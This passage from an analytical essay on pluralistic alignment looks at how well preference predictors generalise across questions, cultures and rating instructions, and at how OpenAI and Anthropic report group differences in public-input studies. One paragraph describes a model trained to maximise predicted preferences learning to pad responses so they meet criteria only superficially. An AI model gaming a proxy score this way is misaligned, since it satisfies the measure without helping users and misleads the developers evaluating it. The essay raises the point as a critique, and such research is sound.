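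The tests of value profiles would have missed most failures of this kind because Sorensen and colleagues held out raters but not questions. In OpinionQA and DICES, the decoder had therefore already learned from other people's answers to the test questions. Safety benchmarks rarely test for these failures either. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only risks that their designers had defined in advance. Only five covered the category that includes models failing on data unlike their training data.

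New users create a different problem, because a relation that holds in most places may reverse in another. In the study of 21 countries, a predictor trained on care scores from seven regions would have got the direction wrong in the eighth, the Chinese cultural sphere. Predictions can also hold for new users, as the *CoVal* scores did for newcomers from 31 countries, although these newcomers judged responses to prompts for which the original participants had already written criteria.

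When the rating task changes, old ratings may no longer apply. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 people ranked responses under an instruction to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences." For many other preference datasets, raters had to apply an external rubric. Someone who enjoys crude jokes may rank one first under the first instruction and last under the second, even though their values haven't changed.

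The responses participants can choose from also limit what a predictor can learn. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats observed judgments as stronger evidence of what people prefer than identity labels, but warns that a dataset can include very different people and still offer them a narrow range of opinions. If all four candidate responses to a question about religion are cautious, a participant who wants a blunt answer can't show it. A predictor trained on those rankings has no basis for forecasting how that person would react to a blunt answer.

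Training a model on a predictor can also make the predictor unreliable. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training a model to maximise their scores could produce wordy responses that satisfy each criterion superficially. Suppose people prefer longer responses because these usually contain more evidence. Length then predicts preference, but a model that learns to add padding will write longer responses that are no more convincing. A team that trains on predicted preferences therefore needs to know which features of a response cause people to prefer it.

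Defenders of prediction can reasonably reply that a team can collect fresh ratings after every change, which is often cheaper than explaining the gap between groups. For example, a team choosing between two versions of its guidelines can assign them to raters at random and measure which produces the smaller gap, without knowing why the groups disagree. This gives the team limited causal knowledge, because it estimates how the choice of guidelines affects the gap. But if both versions fail, the comparison doesn't help the team design a third. An explanation is most valuable when fresh ratings are slow or expensive to collect, or when there are too many possible changes to test them all.

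### What developers say about group differences

In their documents, developers mostly describe differences and make few explicit causal claims. In its 2025 work on public input, OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. It had a version of GPT-5 rank responses according to the Model Spec and found that people agreed with these rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company used people's rankings and written reasons to propose changes, but left disagreement among participants to future research. It also raised the possibility of several default behaviours that reflect different value systems. That approach would need better evidence that differences in values cause the groups to disagree.

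Hitzig and colleagues, also at OpenAI, go further, writing that their method lets readers "inspect why" people prefer a response. Participants ranked the responses before rating the criteria, so some may have chosen criteria that justified their ranking. They also saw six ready-made criteria for each prompt, which the researchers acknowledge may have anchored their answers. The validation study could support a stronger test because, for each prompt, a language model rewrote the same response twice, once to meet extra criteria and once just to make it more helpful and clear. Comparing the two rewrites would show whether meeting the criteria makes people like a response more, but the reported win rates pool this comparison with the others.

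For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude interview 80,508 users about AI in general instead of asking them to rate outputs. People in lower- and middle-income countries were more positive about AI, and the company offers several possible reasons: early adopters may be unusually enthusiastic, people there worried less about jobs, and AI may not yet have affected their work. It calls concern about jobs and the economy the strongest "predictor" of sentiment, which is accurate but doesn't show that the concern caused the sentiment. Claude classified both from the same interview, so it could easily have scored a person as negative just because they spoke at length about losing work.

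Anthropic is similarly cautious in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026), a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. It found that 54 percent of people who use AI at work every day worry about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who never use it. The company says there are "many possible explanations", including that experience teaches people useful skills or shows them what AI can't do.

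Product plans can still assume a cause that the research reports don't establish. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values" as well as local languages and laws. If a national gap in ratings came from poor translation, adapting the model's moral stance to that country would not fix the translation and might create a new problem. In a March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI gives another reason to seek public input, describing collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. People can have a claim to be heard on that question whatever caused their opinions, though the developer still has to understand what they meant.
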